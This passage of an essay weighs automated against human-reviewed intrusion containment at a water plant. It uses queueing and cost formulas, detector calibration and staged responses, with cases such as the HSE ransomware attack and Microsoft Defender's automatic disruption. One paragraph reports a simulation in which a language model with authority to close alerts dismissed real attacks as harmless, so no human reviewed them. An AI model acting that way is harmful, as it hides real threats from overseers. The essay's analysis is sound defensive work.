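Long waits begin well before the reviewer reaches full capacity, because alerts come in bursts and some take longer than others. If they arrive at random and the review times vary widely, the standard formula from queueing theory gives an average wait of

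ρ / (c × (1 − ρ)),

where ρ = a / c is the share of her time that the reviewer is busy. With c = 20, the average wait is 3 minutes at 10 alerts an hour, 12 minutes at 16, 27 minutes at 18 and 57 minutes at 19. A manager who sees that the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time might think the staffing about right. But the average alert would wait 12 minutes, longer than the plant has to isolate the workstation.

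Small differences in reading time therefore matter much more in a busy SOC than in an experiment. At 18 alerts an hour, an explanation that cut the review from 3 minutes to 2.5 would reduce the average wait from 27 minutes to 7.5, while one that added 15 seconds would raise it to more than two hours. This is the best argument for making explanations quick to read, even when a five-second difference would not matter for any single alert.

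Plant operators already have this problem with process alarms. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. That is one every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to read an explanation of each.

### Decoy alerts

An attacker can create such a flood on purpose. In what Huang and Zhu call an informational denial-of-service attack, the attacker triggers many alerts with feints so that the people on duty overlook the real attack or reach it too late. In their example, an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with the wrong password while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins do no damage and take almost no effort, but somebody has to look at the alerts they trigger.

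The reviewer at the water company might normally receive 16 alerts an hour. If an intruder adds 60 decoys within an hour, she will have a backlog of 56 alerts, which takes 2 hours and 48 minutes to clear. If the alert about the workstation is at the end of that queue, her approval will come long after the controller's program has changed.

Software can help the reviewer by combining 60 failed logins into a single alert, so the intruder has to make the decoys look different from one another. A sudden surge of alerts also reveals that something is wrong, which an intruder who has stayed hidden for months may want to avoid. Putting alerts about controllers first, as in the queue for explanations, helps only until the intruder starts triggering decoy alerts about controllers.

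Huang and Zhu propose software that learns when to play down less promising alerts, so that a person can finish inspecting one alert before the next interrupts. In their simulations, this reduced the risk from decoys by up to 20 per cent. The simulated operators were mathematical models based on psychological research, and real people may behave differently. The method also depends on the software choosing the right alerts to play down.

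Removing the reviewer would end the queue that gives an attacker time, but it may also let him choose which machines go offline. If software isolates every suspicious machine without approval, an attacker who can use decoys to make healthy machines look suspicious can have the plant's own defences disconnect them.

### Approval that can change the outcome

Some approvals are only nominal, because the action would have gone ahead whatever the explanation contained. An operator who clicks "approve" two seconds after a 21-word text appears has probably not read it. The human check then delays the response without adding protection, and the record makes the decision look more careful than it was.

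A low rejection rate can mean that approval is a formality, or that the detector is good and gives people few reasons to say no. A better test is to plant false alarms about a simulated workstation among the real ones, so that approving a planted alarm disconnects nothing. If an operator approves 95 per cent of justified isolations and 90 per cent of planted false ones, his review adds very little. If he approves only 30 per cent of the false ones, his review prevents most false containments and may well be worth a few minutes. Rajhans suggests recording which explanations an analyst opened before acting, as evidence of due diligence. This record is easier to collect, but analysts can open an explanation without reading it, and those who know about the record may open everything.

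Reviewers can help most when they have information the detector lacks, such as an engineer's answer over the phone. They also need the authority to refuse approval, and a manager who won't blame them for every refusal that turns out badly.

The outcome also depends on what the software does if nobody answers. For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts, mostly senior managers, about how much independence to give AI. The experts found this hard to decide and weighed their trust in the tool against the type of task, its benefits and its risks. They considered several levels of independence, including software that waits for human approval and software that acts unless a person vetoes it. If the operator is asleep at 02:40, the first kind leaves the workstation connected until morning. The second isolates it when the time for a veto runs out,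 so the operator's review has no influence on the decision.

Even a careful review can't change the outcome if the intruder has altered the controller's program before the manager approves the isolation.

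## Deciding whether to wait: the cost of delay against the cost of a wrong action

Whether an operator should wait for a review depends on how likely the alert is to be real, how much harm a delay or a wrong action would do, and how good the reviewer is. A short formula combines these factors to give the longest review worth waiting for.

### The waiting rule

The formula uses these quantities:

- **p** is the probability that the alert is a real attack.
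- **C** is the cost of containment if the alert is false.
- **K** is the cost of containment if the attack is real.
- **L(t)** is the loss from a real attack if containment comes at time t. L(0) is the loss with immediate containment, and L(∞) the loss without any.
- **d** is the delay caused by the review.
- **s** is the share of false alarms that the reviewer rejects.
- **m** is the share of real attacks that the reviewer wrongly dismisses.

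If the operator acts at once, a real attack costs K + L(0) and a false alarm costs C. The average cost is

p × [K + L(0)] + (1 − p) × C.

If the operator waits, the reviewer approves containment for a share 1 − m of real attacks, and each of these costs K + L(d). The attacks she dismisses cost L(∞). She approves a share 1 − s of false alarms, at a cost of C each, and the false alarms she rejects cost nothing. The average cost is

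p × [(1 − m) × (K + L(d)) + m × L(∞)] + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × C.

Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × s × C > p × [(1 − m) × (L(d) − L(0)) + m × (L(∞) − L(0) − K)].

The left side is the cost of the false containments that the review prevents. The right side is the damage attackers do during the review, plus the damage from attacks the reviewer dismisses, minus the containment cost those dismissals save. A good explanation raises s and lowers m, but it may also lengthen d.

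### The water plant in numbers

Suppose the intruder at the workstation causes $100,000 of damage a minute until the total reaches $10 million after 100 minutes. The reviewer rejects 80 per cent of false alarms (s = 0.8) and dismisses 5 per cent of real attacks (m = 0.05). These figures are invented, and the calculations below are in thousands of dollars.

Isolating the workstation costs 20, whether or not the attack is real. If p is 0.5, the review saves 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 by preventing false containments. Even if the review took no time, the real attacks it dismissed would cost 0.5 × 0.05 × 9,980 = 249.5. The operator should therefore isolate the workstation without waiting. A review could lower the expected cost only if p were below about 3 per cent.

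Stopping the process costs 5,000, so preventing a false stop is worth much more. At p = 0.5, the review saves 0.5 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 2,000 and costs 0.5 × (95d + 250), with d in minutes, so it breaks even at about 39 minutes. At p = 0.9, the saving falls to 400 and the cost rises to 0.9 × (95d + 250), so the break-even time drops to about 2 minutes.

| Probability of a real attack | Longest worthwhile wait before isolating the workstation | Longest worthwhile wait before stopping the process |
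|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 39 minutes |
| 70% | None | 15 minutes |
| 80% | None | 8 minutes |
| 90% | None | 2 minutes |
| 95% | None | None |

The same calculation gives the value of an explanation provided before the action. Suppose the explanation takes a minute to produce and read, and raises the share of false alarms the reviewer rejects from 60 to 80 per cent. If the proposed action is to stop the process, the explanation saves an average of $500,000 at p = 0.5, and the extra minute costs about $48,000. At p = 0.9, the explanation saves $100,000 and the minute costs $86,000, so it is barely worth having. If the proposed action is to isolate the workstation, the explanation saves $2,000 at p = 0.5, and the minute still costs $48,000.

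The operator can also choose not to contain the attack. If C and K are equal, immediate containment is better than doing nothing when p is greater than the cost of containment divided by the loss it prevents. That threshold is 0.2 per cent for isolating the workstation and 50 per cent for stopping the process. A review is most valuable at the threshold, where the operator would otherwise have to guess. When p is 50 per cent, stopping the process and ignoring the alert both cost an average of $5 million, while a ten-minute review reduces the average to $3.6 million.

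Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, propose software that applies a threshold of this kind. It updates the probability of an attack as alerts arrive and isolates the network once the expected loss exceeds the cost of containment. Their figures come from the 2023 attacks on the American casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. Dividing their containment cost of $15 million by their expected loss of $92.58 million gives a threshold probability of about 16 per cent. Their model compares only early containment with a later reaction, so it can't show whether a ten-minute review would be worth the delay.

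### Inputs that are hard to know

The loss function L(t) is the hardest input to estimate, and its shape can matter more than its total. The example assumes that damage grows steadily, but at a water plant it may come all at once. Suppose the badly dosed water does no harm until it leaves the tank after 50 minutes, then causes the full $10 million of damage. At p = 0.9, waiting before stopping the process is now worthwhile for up to 50 minutes instead of 2, because the delay causes no damage before then. An operator who knows how long water takes to pass through the tank can therefore make a much better decision than one who only has a more accurate detector.

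The cost of false containment depends on what else is happening at the plant. Isolating a workstation that nobody is using may cost $20,000. If an engineer is using it to correct a dosing fault, the same action could cost $2 million. With that value of C, the operator could justify waiting almost 12 minutes at p = 0.5, so it would be worth calling the engineer before isolating the workstation.

A plant can estimate s and m by inserting simulated alerts, but the results may be worse than managers expect. Layman and Roden's group that saw mostly false alarms had s = 0.77 and m = 0.29. At those rates, once p exceeds about 73 per cent, waiting before stopping the process is never better than stopping it immediately, however quick the review, because a reviewer who misses that many attacks does more harm than good when the alert is probably real.

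Software can also dismiss real attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated 73 attacks on a large company's network and compared two ways of responding. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate machines and close alerts by itself, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the company contained only 17 attacks. The model had closed alerts about real attacks as harmless, so nobody reviewed them.

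The human delays in this simulation came from an assumed distribution, so the 28.7-minute figure is weak evidence about real teams. The comparison is still useful because it shows that an operator could let the software isolate machines immediately without letting it close alerts, two powers that products often combine. The automatic system took 16 actions a day, 2 of them wrong, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. If 14 out of 16 actions are right, p is about 0.88. With the water plant's costs, that is high enough to isolate the workstation at once, but stopping the process could still wait about 3 minutes.

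Finally, the formula treats every harm as a sum of money. A plant that puts safety first, as NIST's guide recommends, may refuse to risk poisoning people whatever the average cost. To do so, it can set a deadline, such as the moment the water leaves the tank, and apply the formula only to delays that end before then.

### When the stated probability is wrong

Operators usually get p, the probability that an alert is a real attack, from the detector's confidence score, which may not be a true probability. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the alerts it scores at 0.9 are real attacks. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* warns that detectors' scores are usually miscalibrated and have no connection to the costs of the decisions people base on them.

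A detector that underestimates p makes the operator wait too long. Suppose it reports 0.5 when the true probability is 0.9, and the operator allows a 30-minute review before stopping the process. The review is within the 39-minute limit that the formula gives for 0.5, but at the true probability it costs an average of $2.4 million more than stopping the process immediately.

Detectors are often overconfident because attacks are much rarer in a plant than in their training data. Suppose half the training records were attacks. A score of 0.9 then means that the evidence is nine times as likely under an attack as under normal activity. If only one in 100 similar logins at the water plant is hostile, the odds are 1 to 99 before the alert and 9 to 99 after it, so the true probability is about 8 per cent. An operator who believes the 0.9 would stop the process instead of waiting ten minutes for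 a review, and stopping would cost an average of $3.6 million more than waiting. Isolating the workstation at once would still be right, because a review before isolating it makes sense only if the probability is 3 per cent or lower. A poor estimate of p matters much less for cheap actions than for expensive ones.

Smaller errors also matter. *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) measured the average gap between intrusion detectors' confidence and how often they were right. The gap was 7.67 percentage points for one deep-learning detector and 4.52 for another, and smaller for the paper's own tree-based system. If the water plant's detector reported 0.9 when the true probability was 0.82, the longest worthwhile wait before stopping the process would be between 6 and 7 minutes instead of 2. An average over all records can also hide much larger errors in the few that trigger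 alerts.

Language models' confidence scores can be even less reliable. Some of the small models that Canale trained to judge alerts gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. One of them wrongly closed 36 per cent of the alerts about types of attack absent from its training data. A rule that lets the software act only above a certain confidence is useless with such a model, because the score never changes.

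Engineers can correct a detector's scores by comparing them with known outcomes. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) combines well-calibrated probabilities with an alert threshold based on the relative harm of false alarms and missed attacks, which is close to what the waiting rule requires. The paper reports tests on two public datasets and leaves live company networks to future work. A small water company may never be able to check such a method on its own data, because it would need dozens of confirmed attacks.

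### Deciding again as evidence arrives

The waiting rule assumes a single decision, but new evidence keeps arriving while the operator waits. Suppose p is 0.5 and the next half-minute of traffic is three times as likely under an attack as under normal activity. The odds of an attack rise from even to 3 to 1, so p becomes 0.75, and the longest worthwhile wait before stopping the process falls from 39 to about 11 minutes. If the traffic is instead three times as likely under normal activity, p falls to 0.25, and stopping the process immediately would cost more on average than doing nothing.

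*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models the use of honeypots to catch malicious insiders. Requiring more evidence reduces false detections but delays true ones. All five comparisons that favoured the lower evidence threshold used a weight of 100 for attack damage and 10 for a false detection. As the weight on attack damage rose relative to that on false detections, the design with the lowest weighted loss caught more attackers (82, 98 and almost 100 per cent) but also produced more false detections (3, 25 and 58 per cent).

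Waiting is more attractive when the defender can undo the damage. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) studies a defender who can wait, defend or reset the system at each step. When attacks are slow and cause no loss until they succeed, and a reset works reliably, the best policy is usually to wait and recover afterwards. An early reset is better if resetting causes little loss. A water plant can reload a controller's original program, but it can't recover poisoned water from the town's pipes, so this argument for waiting applies only before the water reaches them.

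In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained software to make such repeated decisions for a small industrial network. They built a replica with three supervisory computers (one of them an engineering workstation), two controllers and two simulated water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to tamper with the tanks.

The defender can't see how far the attacker has got. The attacker may not have discovered a given computer yet, or may have discovered it, scanned it, broken into it, or inspected it and learned how it controls the tanks. Each tank is working normally or corrupted. Every 30 seconds, the software receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the parts of the network, three for traffic between the supervisory computers and the office network, and two for traffic to and from the controllers. Ordinary work also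 affects these counts, so a high number doesn't prove there is an attack.

After each set of counts, the software can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process or reset everything. A reset reboots the target, renews its passwords and changes its network address, which may briefly interrupt operations. The software tries to minimise the total cost over 100 periods, or 50 minutes, using these costs:

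| State or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computer scanned | 0.2 per period |
| Computer broken into | 1.5 per period |
| Computer inspected for control of the tanks | 3.5 per period |
| Tank corrupted | 10 per period |
| Resetting a computer | 2 |
| Resetting a tank process | 3 |
| Resetting everything | 12 |

This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions about a system whose true state is hidden. The best strategy depends on the defender's belief, a probability for each possible state. To update the belief each period, the software predicts how the state will have changed since the last one, then gives more weight to the states that make the new packet counts likely. There are 7,500 possible states, too many for an exact calculation at every step, so the best of the trained strategies instead updates a set of 500 guesses about the true state.

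Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods of traffic over 14 days to learn which packet counts go with which attacker actions. They would have needed about 100 million periods, or 95 years, to learn how the counts vary with every combination of state and defensive action. They therefore assumed that the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at the time. They then trained the software by trial and error in a faster simulation, which took about an hour on a laptop processor.

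The strategies faced three attackers on the replica: one that heads straight for the tanks, one that explores first, and one that avoids computers the defender has recently reset. The strategy with 500 guesses came close to the cost of an ideal defender who can see everything. It also did better than two strategies that received only recent packet counts, and in the simulation it beat a simple threshold rule. Giving a strategy the last four sets of counts instead of only the latest one generally made it perform worse.

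These results depend on advantages that a real plant wouldn't have. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the best strategy uses a model of the attacker's behavior to update its estimates. Le and Stadler did not study whether the strategy would work against other attacks or on another network, and they trained and tested it only against active attackers. A plant may go for years without an intrusion, so software trained as if one would come within the hour could reset healthy machines far too often.

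The chosen costs also favour quick action. Resetting a tank process costs 3, less than the damage a corrupted tank does in one 30-second period, but in the invented water-plant example, stopping the process costs as much as 50 minutes of damage. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they left out operational safety, which would limit what the defender may do, and plan to include it in later tests on industrial equipment. The fixed cost of 3 doesn't reflect that some resets in a real plant might be unsafe while a pump is running or a chemical is being dosed.

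Tracking the belief is useful even without automatic resets. Pogorelec suggests a screen that shows the probability that an intruder has broken into each computer. The operator could watch p rise or fall during a review and stop waiting when the rest of the review was no longer worth the delay.

### Harm from hesitation

The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), shows the harm that delay can do. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, found that the attacker first infected a workstation on 18 March and reached the HSE's servers on 7 May. Antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike, a tool that ransomware groups often use, on six servers that day, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services. On 12 May, a hospital alerted the HSE to malicious activity, and on 13 May the antivirus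 provider emailed the HSE's security team about unhandled threats. The attacker started the ransomware at 1 a.m. on 14 May.

The HSE then switched off all its IT systems. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, puts the HSE's spending on the attack in 2021 at €51 million, excluding staff time and the costs of hospitals run by voluntary organisations. Radiation treatment stopped in five centres for several days, and decrypting all the servers took 130 days. The recovery could have taken much longer if the attacker had not released a decryption key after a week.

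Two other organisations faced the same attacker that week and acted on their alerts. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin blocked access to its systems. The Department of Health learned of the malware on 13 May, called in outside help and installed a security tool the same day. When the attacker tried to deploy ransomware there on 14 May, the tool prevented most of the damage. The department also shut down some services and had no email until 20 May, but this disruption was small compared with the HSE's. The comparison isn't exact, because the HSE had over 70,000 devices and the attacker had been inside its network for much longer.

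According to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*, PwC found that the HSE had too little security expertise to understand what the detections meant. A clear explanation on 7 May might therefore have sped up the response, even though nobody at the HSE was waiting for software to provide one. Taking ten minutes to produce it would hardly have mattered, because the ransomware was still almost a week away. Automatically isolating the six servers might also have prevented much of the damage, but it could have interrupted care if those servers were running clinical systems.

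### Outages caused by the defence

Part of the disruption in Ireland came from the containment. The HSE's shutdown affected every system, including those the ransomware hadn't encrypted. At some voluntary hospitals, local systems generally kept working, and the Comptroller and Auditor General reports that the main problems came from losing access to the national ones. Doctors could still take X-rays but couldn't look up a patient's earlier images. The shutdown was a response to a real attack, so its cost belongs in K. The HSE might have been able to disconnect less if it had acted earlier.

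The MGM attack shows how hard it is to separate the cost of containing an attack from the damage it would do if nobody contained it. MGM refused to pay a ransom and shut down servers and core systems by hand, which disabled reservations, digital room keys and slot machines. Hossain and Calboreanu say that this shutdown caused losses of more than $100 million, yet they use MGM's losses to estimate the damage from an uncontained attack. Their software could therefore order a shutdown to prevent losses that, in MGM's case, came mostly from the shutdown itself. Their model also uses a containment cost of $15 million, the same as the estimated ransom that Caesars paid, but a ransom doesn't measure the cost of isolating a network.

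Automatic protection has also caused outages when there was no attack. In April 2010, an update made McAfee's antivirus software mistake a legitimate Windows XP system file for a virus and quarantine it. Computers in hospitals, police forces and universities restarted repeatedly. Because the same error affected every machine with the update, multiplying the probability of one false alarm by the harm it usually causes would have badly underestimated the risk. A water company that runs the same detector at 20 pumping stations has this problem too, since a single error could disconnect all of them in the same minute.

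In industrial systems, a false reading can be enough to cause a shutdown. In March 2008, an engineer updated a computer on the office network of the Hatch nuclear plant in the US state of Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control network. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the reactor's cooling water and shut the reactor down for about two days.

A small protective action can also have widespread effects. During the North American blackout of August 2003, a relay in Ohio mistook a heavy load on a power line for a short circuit and disconnected the line. Other lines then overloaded and disconnected, and about 50 million people lost power. There was no time for human review, and disconnecting a line usually does little harm. But an operator who estimates the cost of a wrong action (C) from ordinary days will miss the rare case in which one disconnection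 leads to hundreds of others.

All of these systems acted on fixed rules that engineers could read, not on the kind of AI that now detects intrusions, so an interpretable model would not by itself have prevented the outages. A reviewer might have caught the antivirus error after it affected the first few machines, and someone who checked the actual water level at Hatch would have seen that it was normal.

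### Attackers who provoke containment

An attacker can also cause an outage by making the defence act against healthy equipment. In August 2023, somebody sent trains in Poland false "radio-stop" signals, which activate a train's emergency brake. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that the signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions over the weekend, and that a simple walkie-talkie seems to be enough to send them. Police arrested two men on suspicion of sending the signal three times on one Sunday morning, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023).

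The motive is disputed. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* quotes a Polish security official who said the sabotage was allegedly in support of Russia, while a cybersecurity website cited by Notes from Poland described it as most likely a prank. The motive makes little difference to the design of the system. The brakes worked as intended, and making drivers wait for an explanation could cause a collision when the danger is real. A signal that the train can verify would be a better remedy, because it would prevent false stops without delaying genuine ones.

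The Tor network, which hides its users' identities by sending their traffic through thousands of volunteer-run computers called relays, had a similar problem in October 2024. Attackers sent port scans, which look for open connections on other computers, and forged the sender addresses so that the scans seemed to come from Tor. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that the scans triggered automated complaints to internet providers, which took some relays offline. A Tor Project representative said between 50 and 150 relays were affected, according to OCCRP's *Unknown hackers crashed the darknet during the US election*.

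The attackers didn't have to break into any relays. Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* reports that the attack had no effect on users and investigators had the source shut down on 7 November, but some relay operators had to persuade their providers to reinstate their accounts. Tor could manage without 100 relays because it has thousands, whereas the water plant may have only one engineering workstation.

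Such attacks make the waiting rule harder to apply. A forged alert is part of a real attack, but isolating the machine identified in it won't stop the attacker. For containment decisions, p must therefore be the probability that the specific action would stop an attack, and anyone who can forge the evidence can make the detector overestimate p. At the invented costs, two water plant stops triggered by forged alerts would do as much damage as the $10 million attack that stopping the process is meant to prevent.

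A review helps only if the reviewer has evidence the attacker can't forge. The explanation "this machine scanned 5,000 others" may accurately describe why the detector raised an alert, even if the packets it received were forged. An analyst who checks the machine's own records and finds no such traffic can reject the alert.

Some attackers may trigger alarms to discredit a defence rather than to cause an outage. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "nuisance" adversary who does this repeatedly, perhaps so that administrators disable or ignore the defence before another attack. If false alarms stopped the water plant three times in a week, its manager would probably switch off automatic stopping. A later real attack would then continue until somebody was awake to approve the stop.

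## Staged response: a limited action first, heavier actions after review

At the water plant, the waiting rule favoured isolating the workstation immediately but often left time for a review before stopping the process. In a staged response, the software therefore first takes a limited action that staff can undo, and a person then decides whether a heavier one is justified.

### The steps

1. The detector scores the activity, and the software looks up how important the affected machine is and what depends on it.
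2. The software selects a first action from a list that people approved earlier, based on the score and the machine's importance.
3. It carries out the action, starts a timer and records what it changed, so that it can restore the previous state.
4. With the action already in force, it computes the explanation and sends it to a person.
5. The person confirms the action, narrows it, extends it, escalates to a heavier one or reverses it.
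6. If nobody answers before the time runs out, a rule set in advance determines whether the action ends, continues or gives way to a milder one.
7. After ending an action, the software checks that the restriction has really gone and keeps watching the machine.

At 02:40, the software isolates the workstation for 30 minutes. A second later, the explanation appears on the operator's screen, and he phones the engineer. If the engineer is at the plant fixing a dosing fault, the operator reconnects the workstation. If the engineer was asleep at home, the operator extends the isolation, compares the controllers' programs with stored copies and stops the process if any program has changed.

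The operator needs different information for each of his two decisions. The detector's reasons for the alert help him decide whether to reverse the workstation's isolation. To decide whether to stop the process, he has to know what the workstation sent to the controllers before it went offline, and a list of the features that most influenced the score may not include that.

### A ladder of actions

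The table lists possible actions at the water plant from mildest to most drastic. The last column shows one possible division of authority, which the plant's managers would have to settle before any incident.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Side effects | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record more of the workstation's traffic | Yes | Uses storage and computing power | Software |
| Cap its connections | Yes, in moments | Slows a genuine engineer; a few commands still get through | Software |
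| Block program changes to the controllers | Yes, but the engineer may have to repeat an interrupted upload | Nobody can correct a faulty dosing program over the network | Software |
| Disable the engineer's account | Yes, in minutes | Locks the engineer out of other machines too | Software |
| Isolate the workstation | Yes, in minutes, but readings missed in the meantime may be lost | Operators lose any view or control they had through it | Software; the operator if engineering work is under way |
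| Reset a controller and reload its program | Only partly | Interrupts control of pumps or dosing; can erase evidence | Operator and engineer together |
| Stop the process | Slowly; restoring supply may take hours | The town lives on stored water | Operator on duty |

A response doesn't have to go through every rung. If a controller's program has already changed, the operator should consider a stop straight away.

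### How much time the first action gains

Suppose isolating the workstation slows the damage from $100,000 to $10,000 a minute, with the rest coming from changes the intruder has already made. All other figures are the same as in the waiting rule, with p at 0.9. Stopping the process immediately costs an average of 5,000, in thousands of dollars. Isolating the workstation and then reviewing the stop for d minutes costs

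20 + 0.9 × [0.95 × (5,000 + 10d) + 0.05 × 10,000] + 0.1 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 4,845 + 8.55d.

If the software isolates the workstation first, a review of up to about 18 minutes costs less than the $5 million for an immediate stop. Without the isolation, the cost in thousands of dollars is 4,825 + 85.5d, where d is the length of the review in minutes, and the limit falls to about 2 minutes. A ten-minute review therefore costs $680,000 more than an immediate stop if the workstation stays connected, but $70,000 less if the software isolates it first.

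The gain depends on how much the first action slows the damage. If isolation only halves the rate of damage, the operator has less than 4 minutes. If the intruder has already altered the controllers and isolation achieves nothing, the operator has slightly less time than without it, because isolation still costs the plant $20,000.

Staging doesn't prevent the reviewer from dismissing real attacks, so at p = 0.95 even an instant review still isn't worthwhile. The calculation assumes that she reconnects the workstation when she dismisses an alert. Keeping the workstation isolated until a second person has checked the controllers would reduce the harm from a wrong dismissal.

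### Tolay's edge gateway

Tolay's framework of June 2026, which has not been tested, describes a staged response in detail. It is designed for a gateway, a small Linux computer that carries the traffic of a group of connected devices. Short programs in the core of the operating system check each packet against a table of current restrictions and let it through or drop it. Detection, the choice of action and explanation run separately and affect traffic only by changing the table. Packets therefore don't wait for these steps, but the first hostile packets get through before the table changes.

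The controller, the program that chooses the action, collects more data when it detects a weak anomaly. It can apply a rate limit when the risk is moderate or high, and can temporarily block a non-critical device when there is high-confidence evidence against it. If signs of a break-in are strong or repeated, the controller requests quarantine, which may require a firewall or network switch outside the gateway. Rate limits expire, but an administrator normally decides when a quarantine ends.

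Critical devices, such as industrial controllers and hospital monitors, get narrower and shorter restrictions, and a person should normally confirm anything disruptive. This reduces the harm from false alarms, but it also makes the automatic response weakest on the most important machines. A single rating for importance mixes up the harm from disconnecting a machine with the harm an intruder could do with it. The water plant should rate the two separately, because disconnecting its engineering workstation would do fairly little harm on most nights, while an intruder could do great harm with it.

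Parallel explanation also has a drawback, because on a small gateway it competes with detection for the same processor. To keep a flood of alerts from overloading the processor, Tolay proposes explaining only selected events. Planned tests include running the controller without explanations, with explanations in parallel and with explanations before the action. They would also measure how often rollback succeeds, whether time limits end when they should and how often the system wrongly blocks critical devices. An operator would need these measurements, and Tolay's later timings of detectors and explanations don't replace them.

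The gateway can restrict only traffic that passes through it. If the workstation and the controllers share a local switch, the intruder's commands may never reach the gateway.

### Automatic containment in commercial software

Some commercial products already act first, with review afterwards. One example is automatic attack disruption, part of Microsoft's Defender security software. It combines alerts from computers, user accounts, email and other sources into a single incident, identifies what the attacker controls, and contains it. It can block an account on protected computers, disable the account altogether, make other computers block communication with a suspicious device, or isolate a device from the network for a limited time. Staff can undo all of these actions.

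In August 2026, Microsoft published the timeline of an isolation at QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software decided on isolation 102 seconds later, began it after another 14 seconds and completed it 12 seconds after that. Staff did not have to act. Combining and assessing the evidence took about 80 per cent of the 128 seconds, so faster enforcement would have saved little time.

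The 128 seconds don't include the time before the first alert. The user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had most of an hour. Microsoft saw no attempt to reach other computers before the isolation, so it is impossible to know how much damage the isolation prevented. This is also a single case that the vendor chose to publish. The trade site Cyber Security News reports that the product halts ransomware in three minutes on average, but there appears to be no independent test of that claim.

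Microsoft says it maintains at least 99 per cent precision for containment actions, meaning that no more than one in 100 is a mistake. It tests new detectors in audit mode before releasing them widely, and its experts help classify the results. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses, and it covers Microsoft's customers as a whole. Precision could be lower at a water plant, where attacks are rare and engineers do unusual things at night.

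Microsoft's configuration guide explains that automatic attack disruption acts without manual approval even on devices set to "semi" automation. A plant that chooses this middle setting may therefore wrongly expect a person to approve every action. To prevent automatic disruption, an operator has to choose "no automated response" for the device group.

Full isolation applies only to end-user workstations. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, it excludes servers, the domain controllers that manage accounts, and other critical assets, and Microsoft offers milder forms of blocking for these. The water plant would have to check how the software classifies its engineering workstation.

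Automatic containment is most useful when few people are at work. Microsoft reports that in August 2023 its security software contained a user account at a medical research laboratory after the first sign of an attack appeared at about 4 a.m. on a Friday. But containing one account may not be enough. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes an attack on a manufacturer in which the software contained one account and the attackers continued with a domain administrator's account, which has wide powers over the network. A first action therefore has to lead quickly to a search for what else the attacker controls.

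### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at Polish energy sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

At the large plant, the attackers used a central Windows server to spread a wiper, a program that destroys data. The antivirus software didn't recognise it. A second product, which monitors what programs do on each computer, detected the wiper when it began to change decoy files placed there for that purpose. The product then stopped the overwriting on more than 100 machines where it had already started.

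Waiting for approval would have made little sense here. The wiper was fast because it overwrote only scattered parts of each file, and the rule and the reason for blocking it were both simple. The program was changing a file that no legitimate program should touch. The case is good field evidence for blocking a single program automatically, but it doesn't show that software should disconnect machines or stop a turbine.

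The attackers were still inside the network after the block, and they tried again the same day with a slightly modified wiper, which also failed. The new files have compilation times of 13:17 and 14:10 UTC, though these are easy to forge. The attackers also started a small Linux system on a server and overwrote parts of its disks. Security software that runs inside Windows can't protect a disk once another operating system controls the machine.

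The automatic action in December worked, but there had been earlier chances to act. Months before, the monitoring software had detected a probable theft of passwords from a computer's memory, and nobody followed up the alerts far enough to clear the network. Although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible, removing the intruders and changing the stolen passwords might have prevented the December attack.

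Nothing comparable blocked the attack at the wind and solar farms. At most of them, the attackers loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that link the site to the grid operator, and the controllers then restarted endlessly. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators could no longer control them remotely.

### When operators lose sight of the process

The loss of contact with the wind and solar farms resembles what a defender would cause by isolating a substation. According to CERT Polska, the loss of contact did not threaten the stability of the Polish grid, and even losing the output of all 30 sites would not have done so at the time. Isolating a workstation at a water plant is riskier if operators can see the chlorine level only on that workstation.

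A second display with its own connection would solve that problem. Another remedy is selective isolation, which Microsoft supports by letting customers choose which services stay connected. Neither the QNET case nor the Polish attacks tested this in a control room.

Blocking only program changes would be narrower still, but the plant would need a firewall that can parse the controllers' protocol. Siemens controllers receive both requests for readings and stop commands through network port 102. Tolay's gateway could block that port, but by default it examines packet headers and traffic statistics rather than contents, so it couldn't distinguish the two. The plant would also have to test the firewall rule on its own equipment beforehand.

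### Actions that staff cannot fully undo

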